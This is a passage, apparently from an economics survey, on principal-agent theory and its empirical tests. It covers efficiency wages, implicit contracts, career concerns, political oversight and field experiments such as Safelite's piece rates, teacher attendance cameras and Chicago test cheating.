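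The model simplifies what happened. The bank's goals were thresholds, and employees who missed them feared for their jobs, so the pressure was greatest on those just short of a target. The model also assumes that the agent has no scruples about *e₂*. Many people do have them, and Holmström allows that an agent may morally dislike manipulating the measure. Such people would avoid *e₂* when alpha is low, so a bank could raise its targets for some time before the false accounts appeared.

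Checking progress more often didn't help, because the daily figures counted the same accounts. Asking customers to confirm that they wanted the accounts would have separated *e₁* from *e₂*. Wells Fargo abolished its product sales goals for branch employees in 2016, which is the best choice in the model when *h* is at least 1 and the bank has no better measure.

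## Reputation and oversight without an enforceable contract, 1982 to 2005

After Wells Fargo dropped its sales goals, it still needed its branch staff to do their jobs. Employers in this position often know roughly who works well, even though they couldn't prove it in court. They can dismiss people who slack, promise a bonus to people who don't, or rely on their staff's wish to impress future employers. All these methods work only if the person has something to gain or lose later.

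### A job worth keeping

Shapiro and Stiglitz (1984), in *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device*, studied employers who pay a fixed wage and can punish shirking only by dismissal. In a simplified case, shirking saves a worker 10 in effort, and his employer catches it one time in five. If keeping the job is worth *V* more to him than losing it, shirking costs him *V*/5 on average. He works only if

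0.2 × *V* ≥ 10, which means that *V* must be at least 50.

An employer who caught shirkers twice as often would need a *V* of only 25, so closer inspection can replace higher pay. The extra pay corrects the incentive failure because workers lose more if they are caught, but it doesn't help the employer detect shirking.

The wage that makes a job worth 50 more than the alternative depends on how quickly a dismissed worker would find another one. In the model, it must be at least

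*z* + *e* + (*e*/*q*)(*b*/*u* + *i*),

where *z* is unemployment benefit, *e* the cost of effort, *q* the chance of detection, *b* the chance of losing the job for some other reason, *u* the unemployment rate and *i* the interest rate. The first two terms make up for lost benefit and effort, and the last is a premium for not shirking. Suppose that in each month *e* is 10, *q* is 0.2, *b* is 0.02 and *i* is 0.01.

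| Unemployment rate | Average months to find a job | Monthly premium |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.0 | 50.5 |
| 5% | 2.6 | 20.5 |
| 10% | 5.6 | 10.5 |
| 20% | 12.5 | 5.5 |

At full employment no wage premium is large enough to deter shirking, because a dismissed worker can immediately find an equally good job. Firms can't all pay more than each other, but as they try to, wages rise and they hire fewer people. The resulting unemployment makes dismissal costly. The unemployed would work for less, but employers know that anyone hired at a lower wage would shirk.

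Workers could instead hand over a deposit that they lose if they shirk. Many couldn't afford it, and an employer could falsely accuse a worker to keep the money. Shapiro and Stiglitz point out the same weakness in wages that rise with seniority. A young worker accepts low pay in return for high pay later, and the firm gains by dismissing him just before the high pay begins. A reputation for honesty restrains the firm only partly, since job applicants seldom know whether earlier dismissals were fair.

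The model predicts higher wages where shirking does more damage or is harder to detect. Shapiro and Stiglitz cited evidence that firms with more machinery pay more to apparently similar workers, though the difference in pay could have other causes. They didn't claim to explain most unemployment, and thought their account fitted low-paid manual jobs best.

### Promises that no court will enforce

A firm can also promise a bonus for good work that both sides can see but neither can prove. MacLeod and Malcomson (1989) analysed such implicit contracts, which no court will enforce. They last only if they are self-enforcing, meaning that each side prefers to keep its word.

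Suppose a firm keeps a surplus of 10 in each period, after paying bonuses, for as long as its workers trust it. If it breaks its promise, it saves one bonus and loses all its later surpluses. When it values money next period at a fraction *δ* of money now, those surpluses are worth

10 × (*δ* + *δ*² + *δ*³ + …) = 10*δ*/(1 − *δ*).

At a *δ* of 0.9 this is 90, so workers can believe a promise of up to 90. At 0.5 the limit is 10. A firm that may soon close has a low *δ*, and its workers are right to doubt its promises even if it has always kept them. Workers may also misjudge what the firm has to lose. Halac (2012) studied relationships whose value isn't known to both sides.

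MacLeod and Malcomson (2023) explain in their retrospective, *Implicit Contracts, Incentive Compatibility, and Involuntary Unemployment*, that good performance is possible if the two parties' combined discounted future gain is at least as large as the agent's cost of performing, however they divide that gain. If the worker gets it, he works because he fears dismissal, as in Shapiro and Stiglitz's model, and if the firm gets it, it pays the promised bonus because it fears losing the worker.

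This helps to answer Lorne Carmichael's 1985 objection that hidden effort alone doesn't imply unemployment, because firms that can use bonuses don't need to leave workers better off than the unemployed. MacLeod and Malcomson agree that unfilled vacancies can serve the same purpose as unemployment by giving employers something to lose. In later work they argued that bonuses should be common where jobs are cheap to create, as in services, and high wages where jobs are expensive to create. Bonuses for sales staff and the five dollars a day that Ford paid its factory workers fit this pattern.

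Threats to end a relationship have the same weakness as fixed fines and spending caps. After one side cheats, both would gain by forgetting it and carrying on, but then cheating goes unpunished. Jonathan Levin showed in 2003 that the two can keep working together efficiently if the cheat gives up his share of the future gains, which leaves the injured party no reason to renegotiate. This works when neither side minds risk, but may fail if one does.

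Levin also considered results that depend partly on luck. Under certain conditions, the best contract for an agent who doesn't mind risk pays a single bonus if the result passes a threshold. The firm can credibly promise only a limited amount, so it should offer the full amount for every result that is better evidence of good work than of poor work, and nothing for the rest. In contrast, the pay of Holmström's repairer, whose contract a court would enforce, varied with every extra hour his machine ran.

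### When a better measure weakens a promise

Most firms combine promises with performance measures that they can prove. *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 1993) gives the example of Lincoln Electric, which pays piece rates but in a typical year bases half of a worker's pay on managers' judgement of qualities such as cooperation and dependability. This gives workers a reason to do things that piece rates don't reward. Sears had no such safeguard when it paid its car mechanics according to the profit on repairs. The mechanics misled customers into buying unnecessary repairs, and Sears abolished the scheme in 1992.

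In Baker and colleagues' model, a smaller bonus gets less work done, which shrinks the surplus that makes the bonus believable. In their example, a worker may produce something worth 1, and the ideal bonus is also 1. Workers can believe the firm will pay it if the firm's discount rate is 5%. At 7%, the largest believable bonus is 0.89. At 10%, no bonus is believable, so a modest rise in the discount rate can end the arrangement.

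A provable measure can make a firm's promises harder or easier to believe, depending on what the firm could earn without trust. Without such a measure, the firm with a surplus of 10 and a *δ* of 0.9 can credibly promise a bonus of up to 90. If a decent measure would let it earn 8 from an ordinary enforceable contract, breaking its word costs it only 2 a period, and the largest bonus it can credibly promise falls to 18. But if the measure is too poor to support the business by itself, a firm that breaks its word still has to close. In that case, if using the measure alongside the promise raises the surplus to 12, the firm can promise up to 108.

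When a firm improves its accounting, its workers may stop trusting its discretionary bonuses. Baker and colleagues show that this can happen even when those bonuses alone would have produced the first-best outcome. Comparing pay before and after the change would make the new measure look more important than the old promises, but would not show what the firm had lost.

### Working for the next employer

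People also work hard to impress employers who have promised them nothing. Eugene Fama argued in 1980 that managers' concern for their reputations often makes incentive contracts unnecessary. Holmström tested this argument with a model in *Managerial Incentive Problems* (1999), which he wrote in 1982.

In the model, a manager's output each year is the sum of his ability, his effort and luck. Nobody knows his ability, including him. Employers compete to hire him, so the wage they set at the start of each year equals the output they expect from him, given his record. His effort that year can't change that wage, so he works only to raise his later wages.

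Suppose that employers are initially as uncertain about his ability as they are about a year's luck. In year 2, their estimate gives equal weight to their first impression and his first year's output, so an extra unit of output in year 1 adds 1/2 to his wage. It adds 1/3 in year 3, when they have two years of output to consider, then 1/4, and so on. If he values each year at 0.9 of the year before and effort costs him *e*²/2, his effort in year 1 is

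0.9 × 1/2 + 0.9² × 1/3 + 0.9³ × 1/4 + … ≈ 1.56.

In the first best, it would be 1 every year.

| Year of career | Effort |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.56 |
| 4 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.53 |
| 20 | 0.32 |

In Holmström's model, a manager works too hard at first, when each result strongly affects what employers think of his ability, and too little once they know it well. Employers know how hard people work early on and allow for it when they judge his results. If he worked less, they would therefore think him less able, a situation Holmström compares to a rat race.

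If ability keeps changing, employers never finish learning about it, so effort doesn't fade away. When the yearly changes in ability vary as much as luck does, effort in this example settles at about 0.85. It reaches 1 only if the manager cares as much about the future as the present, so Fama was right only under narrow conditions. *Corrigendum to "Managerial Incentive Problems"* (Heinsalu, 2018) corrected errors in this part of the math without changing the general results.

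Career concerns can also misdirect effort. Suppose a manager has an even chance of being talented, and a project will succeed 80% of the time if he is and 40% if he isn't. A success would raise the estimated chance that he is talented to 2/3, and a failure would lower it to 1/4. On average it stays at 1/2, so investing puts his reputation at risk with no expected gain. If he dislikes risk, he will tell his employer that he found nothing worth investing in.

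The manager would prefer a project that succeeds 60% of the time whoever runs it, because a failure wouldn't count against him. The firm cares about what a project earns, so both projects are equally good for it if they pay the same on success and failure.

The problem is worse if the manager can't prove how promising a project looked. His employer assumes that he invests only when the prospects are good, so a failure makes him look especially bad. He therefore skips the weaker projects, and the employer comes to expect even better prospects from those he accepts. In Holmström's example, this continues until he invests in nothing, even though he doesn't mind risk. Talented managers who know their own ability might behave differently, since taking a risk would give them a chance to prove it.

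### Overseeing a public agency

Public officials usually have secure jobs and nearly flat pay, which may suit work with many unmeasured tasks but leaves politicians few rewards to give or withhold. The American Interest's *Principled Agents* (2013) adds that a private firm can judge performance by profit, whereas public officials answer to competing politicians, each with some democratic authority. It also notes that officials often know more than their superiors about what the goals should be. A vague mandate is therefore partly a failure of specification, which closer inspection can't repair.

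*The New Economics of Organization* (Moe, 1984) introduced the economists' models to political scientists, who had largely overlooked Mitnick's earlier work. Moe described democratic government as a chain of delegation, in which voters rely on politicians, politicians on senior officials, and senior officials on their staff. Politicians and senior officials are both agents and principals, so a politician with poor incentives may also be a poor supervisor.

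In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, McCubbins and Schwartz (1984) challenged the view that the US Congress neglected its duty to oversee federal agencies. They distinguished "police patrols", in which Congress looks for misconduct itself, from "fire alarms", in which it sets up ways for the people affected to complain. Congress may prefer fire alarms because other people do most of the searching.

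For example, suppose an agency makes 10,000 decisions a year and 100 are seriously wrong. A patrol that checks 500 at random will find about five of the errors. If half the people harmed complain, Congress learns of 50 of the errors. Even if another 200 people complain without good reason, Congress has only 250 cases to examine. A lack of committee activity is therefore weak evidence that nobody is monitoring the agency.

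Both methods address observation failure, but alarms work only if the people harmed know about the harm and have a reason to speak up. Kerr's insurer seldom heard from customers it had overpaid. An agency that is too lenient with a factory will hear no complaint from the factory, and the neighbours may not know that their air is polluted. Patrols are better suited to harm that is hidden or spread thinly over many people.

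Fire-alarm oversight also works only if someone responds to the alarms. Hall and Miler (2008) note that legislators sometimes have to intervene in agency decisions for formal controls to work. MacDonald and McGrath (2016) report that committees devote considerable resources to monitoring agencies, often after complaints. Using new data, Selin (2023) found that Congress oversees the executive much more often, and in more ways, than scholars had thought.

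Frequent oversight need not be effective, though. *Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) describes a dispute between scholars who think expert officials can mislead legislators at will and others who think oversight prevents this. Feinstein's *Congress in the Administrative State* supports the second group with evidence that oversight hearings have a sizeable effect on what agencies do.

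Congress can also act before anything goes wrong. In 1987 McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast argued that administrative procedures are a means of political control. An agency may have to announce a proposed rule, invite comments and give reasons for its final decision. These steps give Congress time to object before the policy takes effect, which matters because undoing it later may require a new law that the House, the Senate and the president all accept.

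Such procedures also help with specification failure. Legislators who can't say which pollution limit they will want in ten years can still decide whose evidence the agency must consider. This favours the groups they want the agency to serve, even before they or the agency know what those groups will ask for. But the procedures help only people who take part. In the bindery example, a rule that the repairer consult the neighbours would have helped the music teacher only if she was at home when he called.

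None of this guarantees that the principal stays in charge. Moe (2006) found in *Political Control and the Power of the Agent* that American schoolteachers and their unions were active and influential in electing the authorities meant to govern them. An official whom teachers helped elect has less reason to discipline them, even if she can see clearly what they do.

### Several principals with different aims

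Most agencies answer to several committees as well as a president. In 1986 Douglas Bernheim and Michael Whinston developed a general theory of common agency, in which several principals separately try to influence the same agent. To illustrate the problem with the earlier model of linear pay, suppose again that effort costs *e*²/2 and that *r* and the noise *σ*² are both 1. A single principal who gains 1 from each unit of effort sets alpha at 1/2.

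Now suppose two principals each gain 1/2 per unit. The agent responds to the sum of their alphas. A principal who strengthens her own incentive has to compensate him for all the extra risk, but shares the benefit of his extra work with the other principal. Each therefore sets alpha at only 1/6. With *n* principals, the total is

(sum of their gains per unit) / (1 + *n* · *rσ*²).

If one of them loses from the agent's effort, she will reward him for doing less.

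| Principals' gains per unit of effort | Their separate alphas | Total alpha | Best alpha if they cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/6 and 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 and −1/2 | 5/6 and −2/3 | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| 1 and −1 | 1 and −1 | 0 | 0 |

The middle row could describe an environmental committee that wants more factory inspections and an industry committee that wants fewer. Both push hard, but the inspector has little reason to change what he does. An agency that seems unresponsive may be responding to opposite pressures. Avinash Dixit later used this kind of model to explain weak incentives in government. Politicians seldom pay officials directly, so their alphas stand for budgets, promotions and unpleasant hearings.

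Shared control can also weaken oversight. A legislator who investigates an agency does the work herself, while every legislator who wanted the investigation benefits. Each may leave the work to someone else, so an agency with many overseers can receive less scrutiny than one with a single overseer.

### When watching makes agents conform

Under Holmström's informativeness principle, extra information about an agent never hurts a principal who can write it into a contract and stick to it. Prat (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, showed that extra information can hurt the principal when the agent is motivated by his reputation. Prat distinguished information about what an agent does from information about the consequences.

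In his main example, an agent has to match an action to a situation. Suppose a doctor's patients each have one of two equally common illnesses, A and B, which have different cures. Half of all doctors are able. An able doctor always recognises A but diagnoses B correctly only half the time. Other doctors diagnose either illness correctly half the time. The doctor doesn't know which kind she is, and wants the hospital's director to think she is able.

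If the director sees only whether patients recover, the doctor does best by following her own diagnosis. Her patients then recover 5/8 of the time. After a recovery, the chance that she is able rises to 3/5, and after a failure it falls to 1/3.

If the director also sees the treatment, he can work out which illness the patient had. The table shows how likely he would think it is that the doctor is able, if he expected her to follow her diagnosis.

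| | Patient had A | Patient had B |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor treated A | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Doctor treated B | 0 | 1/2 |

Treating a patient for A makes her look better if the patient has A and no worse if the patient has B. So she treats everyone for A, even when her diagnosis is B. Only half her patients recover, and the director learns nothing about her ability because every doctor does the same.

The doctor ignores useful knowledge because acting on it would look bad. This loss differs from those in most models of hidden action, where the agent avoids effort. Paying her a flat salary doesn't help, since she cares about her reputation. The director would do better to promise not to look at her treatments, but once she has chosen them he will always want to look, because they would help him judge her.

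Revealing actions is safe when no choice looks much more impressive than the others. If able doctors recognised B at least three times in four, the doctor would follow her diagnosis even with the director watching, and the director would learn more about her. It also helps if the director can see the consequences clearly, because a doctor who treats the wrong illness to look clever then has to worry that the patient won't recover.

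This is a reason for caution about police patrols, separate from the resentment that later experiments on distrustful control examined. If inspectors read an official's advice before anyone can judge its results, she may only learn to recommend what a clever official would be expected to say.

Prat found some support for this in law. More than 30 countries with open-government codes allow some secrecy while officials are making a decision, and Sweden releases documents only once the decision takes effect. In 1974 the US Supreme Court defended the principle of confidential presidential advice, arguing that people who expect publicity may "temper candor with a concern for appearances". But officials who want to hide mistakes also benefit from secrecy, so the existence of these rules doesn't show that they serve the public. The economist Niall Hughes describes a similar debate about the committees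 that set interest rates. Alan Greenspan, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, was among those who thought greater openness had been a mistake.

Prat also cites a 1992 study by Josef Lakonishok, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny, which suggested that American pension funds earned lower returns on shares than mutual funds. Mutual fund investors mostly look at yearly returns, while the companies that sponsor pension plans also ask managers to explain their strategies. Prat's model would predict lower returns for pension funds if their managers choose strategies that sound good. However, the clients of the two kinds of fund differ in other ways too, so the comparison can't show that the explanations caused the lower returns.

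## Field and laboratory tests of the theory, 1990s to 2026

The comparison between pension funds and mutual funds shares a weakness with much of the evidence on incentives. Organisations choose pay and supervision to suit their particular staff and customers. If a firm that pays commission sells more than one that pays salaries, the commission may be making people work harder or attracting people who would sell more anywhere. From the 1990s, economists looked for firms that changed a contract while the work stayed the same, and some later persuaded organisations to vary contracts at random.

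### Piece rates for windscreens

During 1994 and 1995, new managers at Safelite, the largest installer of car glass in the United States, moved its installers from hourly wages to a piece rate. The rate averaged $20 for each piece of glass, and the company guaranteed about $11 an hour to anyone whose weekly piece-rate earnings fell short of that. Lazear (2000) reported in *Performance Pay and Productivity* that output per worker rose by 44%.

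An hourly wage comes with a minimum standard, and a fast installer earns nothing extra by exceeding it. Under the new scheme, a slow installer could carry on as before and collect the guarantee, while a fast one could earn more. Average output should therefore rise, both because existing installers work harder and because the job becomes more attractive to fast workers but not to slow ones. In the working paper behind the article, Lazear (1996) separated the two effects using monthly records of 3,707 installers over 19 months. Most had worked under both schemes, so he could compare the same installer's output under each.

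| Comparison | Change in the logarithm of output | Rise in output |
|---|---|---|
| All installers on hourly wages with all on piece rates | 0.36 | 43% |
| The same installer under each scheme | 0.20 | 22% |

The estimates in both rows adjust for month and year, because weather and driving affect the demand for glass. The working paper reports the logarithms directly as percentages (36% and 20%), which slightly understates the effects.

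About five-ninths of the gain came from the same people working harder. The rest came from changes in who did the job, and perhaps from the order in which Safelite switched its workers. Installers in general became more likely to leave after the change, but the most productive became less likely to leave relative to the others. Total paid sick leave fell by almost 60%, yet a given installer took about as much as before. The total fell because people who were often ill had left and been replaced by people who seldom were.

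The firm and its staff shared the gain. A given installer's pay rose by about 10%, while the average labour cost of fitting a piece of glass fell from $44 to $35.

Safelite had unusually good conditions for a piece rate. A computer system already counted each installer's work, and most bad fittings soon showed up as broken windscreens. The installer responsible had to refit the glass in his own time and pay for the replacement, so he had little reason to rush. A bindery assistant who folds booklets and checks them for faults has a very different job, so Safelite's results are little help in deciding how to pay him.

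Safelite also did not choose at random whom to switch first. If the new managers made other improvements in each area when they introduced the piece rate, Lazear's estimate of its effect would include the effects of those improvements. A small experiment in Canada avoided this problem by randomly assigning nine tree planters to piece rates on some days and fixed wages on others. They planted 20% more trees on piece rates, close to the gain Lazear found for a given installer.

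Lazear also considered whether the gain was a reaction to novelty. He found that it grew during an installer's first year on piece rates, though the departure of slower workers might explain some of this. *Anatomy of a Contract Change* reports a large novelty effect on an Indian tea plantation that raised its basic wage and left piece rates unchanged or lower. Output rose by 20 to 80% in the first month, although standard theory predicts less effort after such a change. The increase had vanished after about four months, and by then the standard model described behaviour well. Researchers who saw only the first month's results would have rejected the theory, and most laboratory experiments last just an hour or two.

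### Fruit pickers who held back

Pay can also depend on how a worker compares with colleagues. On a British fruit farm in 2002, managers set the rate per kilo each day so that it fell as the pickers' average output rose. Halfway through the season, they switched to piece rates that did not depend on the average. *Social Preferences and the Response to Incentives* (Bandiera, Barankay and Rasul, 2005) compared the output of the same 142 pickers under both schemes. The average picker was at least 50% more productive under piece rates.

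Self-interest can't easily explain such a large difference. Suppose ten pickers each pick 5 kilos an hour and earn £5. If one of them picks a sixth kilo, the average rises to 5.1. She earns an extra 88p under the relative scheme, compared with £1 under a piece rate, so a selfish picker would work nearly as hard under either. But the relative scheme shares out a fixed total, and her 88p comes entirely from her colleagues, who lose about 10p each.

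Bandiera and colleagues concluded that the pickers held back partly to spare one another, especially when they worked beside friends. They did so only when they could see each other, and stopped when they picked a fruit whose tall bushes hid them from their neighbours. The pickers seem to have had an unspoken agreement to limit their effort, which slower pickers could enforce against anyone who worked too fast. Such agents still pursue their own interests, but the principal has to deal with them as a group.

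The farm changed its scheme only once, so other mid-season changes may have contributed to the jump. Bandiera and colleagues looked for such causes and found none that would explain it, but evidence from a single farm isn't enough to establish how common this behaviour is.

Relative pay caused a different problem in a call centre that raised money from donors. *The Effects of Wage Contracts on Workplace Misbehaviors* reports an experiment with more than 80 workers and 6,500 calls. Relative pay made workers more productive than a fixed wage did, but it also led to considerable cheating and sabotage of co-workers. The results are compatible with those from the farm, where the alternative was a piece rate, because relative pay can get more work out of people than a fixed wage and still be worse than paying each of them for their own output.

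### Who cheats when checks are rare

*Monitoring, Motivation, and Management* (Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues, 2002) reports another call-centre experiment, which varied how closely the employer appeared to be watching. These callers also asked for donations and earned more when they recorded more pledges, so they could gain by inventing pledges. The company phoned some of the supposed donors to check. The researchers arranged for it to check more calls than before but to tell staff about only some of the false pledges it found. Callers therefore thought cheating had become safer, while the researchers could still count how often it happened.

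Many of the callers cheated more when they thought detection was less likely, as the theory predicts, but many others did not change their behavior. Callers who thought the company treated its staff well were less inclined to take advantage of the lower risk.

The researchers varied monitoring but not how well the company treated its employees, so the second finding is harder to interpret. Employees may become more honest when they are treated well, or those who are already honest may judge their employer more kindly. In either case, a firm that stops checking because most of its employees are honest may still lose a lot to the rest.

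### Cameras in the classroom

In rural Rajasthan, the charity Seva Mandir ran small schools with one teacher each, so a school closed whenever its teacher was absent. In August 2003 the teacher absence rate was 44%. The charity then gave cameras to teachers in 57 randomly chosen schools. A pupil photographed the teacher and class at the start and end of each day, and a tamper-proof clock recorded the time. These teachers received 500 rupees a month for attending up to 10 days, plus 50 rupees for each further day. Teachers in 56 comparison schools received a flat 1,000 rupees a month.

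Duflo, Hanna and Ryan (2012), in *Incentives Work*, measured the effect with unannounced visits. Teachers were absent 21% of the time in the camera schools and 42% in the others. After a year, pupils in the camera schools scored 0.17 standard deviations higher, enough to move an average pupil up about seven places in a class of 100.

When visitors found a school open, teachers who could earn the bonus were as likely to be teaching as those in the other group, so there was no sign that they collected the bonus and taught less. Attendance leaves out most of what makes a good teacher, but the main obstacle here seems to have been getting teachers to school. Teachers also rarely cheated the cameras. They had left between two valid photographs in only 4% of the cases where a visit coincided with camera data.

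The cameras brought closer monitoring and a new pay scheme at the same time. An earlier version of the paper by Duflo and colleagues was titled *Monitoring Works*. To find out which change mattered, they used a feature of the bonus that resembles the salesman's monthly target. A teacher who has attended only 5 days with 5 left in the month will earn 500 rupees whatever he does. The camera still records his attendance, but he has no money at stake until the next month starts. Teachers in this position became noticeably more likely to turn up as the new month began, while teachers who had already passed 10 days did not. Fear of the camera would not obviously explain why attendance followed the calendar in this way.

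Duflo and colleagues then modeled each teacher's daily decision and used the model to predict attendance with no bonus. Their preferred version predicted 12.9 days a month, exactly what teachers in the comparison schools worked without cameras. That match would mean the bonus explains the whole improvement and daily monitoring had no effect of its own. This is weaker evidence than the jump between months. The simplest version of the model predicted only 1.3 days, and the later versions were preferred partly because they matched the comparison schools, so the match isn't an independent test of whether monitoring mattered.

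A trial in Uganda tested the effect of bonuses more directly. Head teachers reported on their teachers' attendance, and Cilliers, Kasirye and colleagues (2016), in *Pay for Locally Monitored Performance?*, randomly varied whether the reports affected bonuses. With bonuses, actual attendance was 9 percentage points higher than with reports alone, but reported attendance was 15 points higher.

Money therefore accounted for most of the effect on attendance in both places, but only because somebody recorded who came. The cameras made it possible to tie pay to attendance. Seva Mandir's earlier monitoring had led to scoldings and threats, and the organization dismissed nobody during the trial, even though some teachers were absent for almost entire months.

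### Altered answer sheets

Teachers can change pupils' answers after a test more easily than they can fake a photograph of eight pupils. In 2003 the economists Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt published a study of cheating in Chicago's public schools, using test results from the 1990s that included each pupil's answer to each question.

Jacob and Levitt looked for classes with two unusual features. One was a large rise in scores that disappeared the following year, as it would if the pupils had never learned the material. The other was a suspicious pattern of answers, such as several pupils giving the same answers to a run of questions, or weak pupils missing easy questions and then getting hard ones right. Either feature can have an innocent cause, since an exceptional teacher may raise scores for a year, and pupils who learned the same faulty method will make the same mistakes. Jacob and Levitt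 reasoned that innocent causes would rarely produce both.

Suppose, for example, that 500 of 10,000 classes have extreme changes in scores and 500 have extreme answer patterns. If the two were unrelated, about 25 classes would have both. If 425 have both, somebody probably changed the answers in about 400 of them, though no one can say for certain which 400.

Jacob and Levitt estimated that a teacher or administrator cheated in at least 4 to 5% of Chicago elementary classes each year. Cheating responded to incentives, becoming more common in low-scoring classes after 1996, when the city began to put schools with poor results on probation and to make some failing pupils repeat a year.

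In 2002 the city gave them a chance to check their method by retesting pupils in about 120 classes, with outsiders controlling the answer sheets. Scores fell by more than a year's worth of learning in the suspected classes, but hardly fell in classes that had made large gains without suspicious answers. The method had therefore distinguished good teaching from cheating fairly well.

The estimate is a minimum, because the method can't detect a teacher who allows extra time or reveals questions beforehand. The method also doesn't measure what honest teachers did, so it can't show whether the tests improved teaching overall. In the earlier model of distorted measures, changing answers is the useless activity that raises the score as much as useful work does. Supervising the answer sheets prevents this without weakening the reward for teaching.

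### Riskier jobs often have stronger incentives

According to the formula for linear pay, incentives should be weaker where luck has more influence on results. The evidence for this is poor. In a 2002 survey, Prendergast reviewed studies of executives, farmers, franchisees and sales staff. The studies of executives had conflicting results. Among farmers and franchisees, riskier conditions often went with stronger incentives. Chains, for example, were more likely to franchise outlets in risky markets, and franchising leaves the local operator with most of the profit or loss.

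In 2010 Jed DeVaro and Fidan Kurtulus studied a large sample of British workplaces and found support for Prendergast's explanation that delegation connects risk with performance pay. Their data came from a survey, so they couldn't rule out that some other feature of these workplaces explains the risk, the delegation and the performance pay.

People also choose their jobs, which can hide the predicted effect of risk, that each person's incentive should be weaker in a riskier job. In the earlier formula, alpha = 1/(1 + *rσ*²*c″*), let *c″* equal 1. If a cautious person with an *r* of 3 takes a steady job where the noise *σ*² is 1, the best alpha for her is 1/4. If a bolder person with an *r* of 0.5 takes a job with twice the noise, the best alpha for him is 1/2. The riskier job has the stronger incentive because a bolder person chose it. Daniel Ackerberg and Maristella Botticini found signs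 of such matching in farming contracts from fifteenth-century Tuscany. Risk had little apparent effect on the contracts until they allowed for which tenants worked which land, and then it had the predicted effect.

The prediction may therefore be right about what would happen to one agent in one job, but people have mostly used it to predict which jobs will have performance pay, and it is a bad guide to that.

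### Paying executives for luck

The informativeness principle implies that a company should not let luck that it can measure affect its chief executive's pay. In 2001 Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan tested this with American companies. An oil company's profits rise and fall with the world oil price, which its chief executive can't control. Bertrand and Mullainathan calculated how much of each year's change in performance came from the oil price, and compared how pay responded to that part with how it responded to performance in general. They did the same with exchange rates and with the fortunes of whole industries.

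Bertrand and Mullainathan (2001) found that CEO pay rose about as much for a dollar of company gains due to luck, such as a change in oil prices, as for any other dollar. The effect was weaker in better-governed companies. For example, pay for luck was roughly a quarter to a third lower when a large shareholder sat on the board. They concluded that executives at poorly governed companies had largely gained control of the process that sets their pay. But companies with large shareholders on their boards may differ from others in ways that explain the result.

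*The Value of Informativeness for Contracting* (Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb, 2014) reviews several replies that give reasons why shareholders might want to pay executives for luck. Paul Oyer argued in 2004 that rival firms offer executives more when the industry is booming, so a company whose pay rises with the industry can keep its executives without renegotiating. Radhakrishnan Gopalan and colleagues pointed out that executives can choose how exposed a company is to its industry, and will choose badly if their pay ignores the industry's results. Brookman and Thistle found that luck affects executives' pay much less than skill and the job market do.

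These replies explain dismissals less well. Jenter and Kanaan found that boards also fail to allow for the industry's performance when they decide whether to fire a chief executive, and a board has no need to match rival offers to someone it is about to dismiss.

Chaigneau and colleagues add that removing luck may save very little. In their model, the executive doesn't mind risk and his pay can't be negative. The best contract works like a share option and pays him the amount by which the company's measured value exceeds a threshold. Suppose effort raises that value from 100 to 110, and luck then adds or subtracts 20 with equal probability. The owner sets the highest threshold that still makes effort worthwhile.

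| What effort costs the executive | Threshold with luck | Average pay | Threshold without luck | Average pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 125 | 2.5 | 107.5 | 2.5 |
| 9 | 82 | 28 | 101 | 9 |

When effort costs only 2.5, the owner can set the threshold so high that the executive passes it only if he both works and is lucky. Luck alone then earns him nothing, so removing it saves the owner nothing. When effort costs 9, the threshold has to be low, and an executive who doesn't work would still earn 19 on average from luck, so removing luck saves the owner 19.

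The argument is therefore a better defence of paying ordinary staff for luck than of paying chief executives for it. Chaigneau and colleagues use chief executives as their example of people with strong incentives, for whom a more precise measure is most valuable. Shareholders may have good reasons to pay for some luck, but the link between pay for luck and poor governance and the pattern of dismissals suggest that those reasons don't explain all of it.

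### Fines and signs of distrust

In 1998 Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini tested the prediction that a penalty reduces bad behaviour, or at worst has no effect, at ten private day-care centres in Haifa where parents sometimes collected their children late. After four weeks, six of the centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, then about three dollars, for each child whose parents were more than ten minutes late. Late arrivals at those centres roughly doubled over the next few weeks, with no such change at the other four. When the six centres dropped the fine after twelve weeks, parents continued to arrive late as often as they had while it was in force.

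Gneezy and Rustichini, who published the results in 2000, offered two explanations. The fine may have turned an imposition on the teachers into a service that parents could buy without guilt. Parents may also have learned from the fine that the penalty for lateness was small. Their contracts with the centres didn't mention lateness, and some may have feared a worse response. The second explanation is compatible with entirely selfish parents. Neither explanation implies that a large fine would fail, and the experiment didn't test one. It covered only ten centres in one city.

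Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld (2006) studied control instead of fines. In their Zurich laboratory, a student acting as the agent had 120 points and could give any number of them to a student acting as the principal, who received double the amount given. Before the agent chose, the principal could impose a minimum. A selfish agent gives nothing, or the minimum if there is one, so imposing a minimum should always earn the principal more points.

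| Minimum available | Average given up when the principal did not impose it | Average given up when the principal imposed it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25.1 | 12.2 |
| 10 | 23.0 | 17.5 |
| 20 | 26.7 | 25.4 |

Many agents gave less to principals who set a minimum contribution, and said they saw the minimum as a sign of distrust. The loss was greatest when the minimum was low, because it then offended agents without securing much from the selfish ones. Agents did not react the same way when the experimenters imposed the minimum. A rule that applies to everyone may therefore do less damage than a boss's decision to restrict one person.

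Anthony Ziegelmeyer, Katrin Schmelz and Matteo Ploner repeated the experiment four times with 476 students and published the results in 2012. Agents again resented control, but usually not enough to make it unprofitable. The hidden cost of control seems to be real but smaller than the original experiment suggested, so a principal can't generally expect to earn more by trusting agents than by controlling them.

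Evidence that small payments drive out people's own motivation is similarly mixed. In 2018 Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope published an experiment in which nearly 10,000 online workers pressed two keys in turn for ten minutes. Those with no reward for performance scored 1,521 points on average, while those who earned one cent per 1,000 points scored 1,883. Pressing keys carries no moral obligation that a payment could weaken, so the experiment doesn't contradict the Haifa result, but it suggests that such results depend on an existing obligation.

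### Whether the theory assumes too much selfishness

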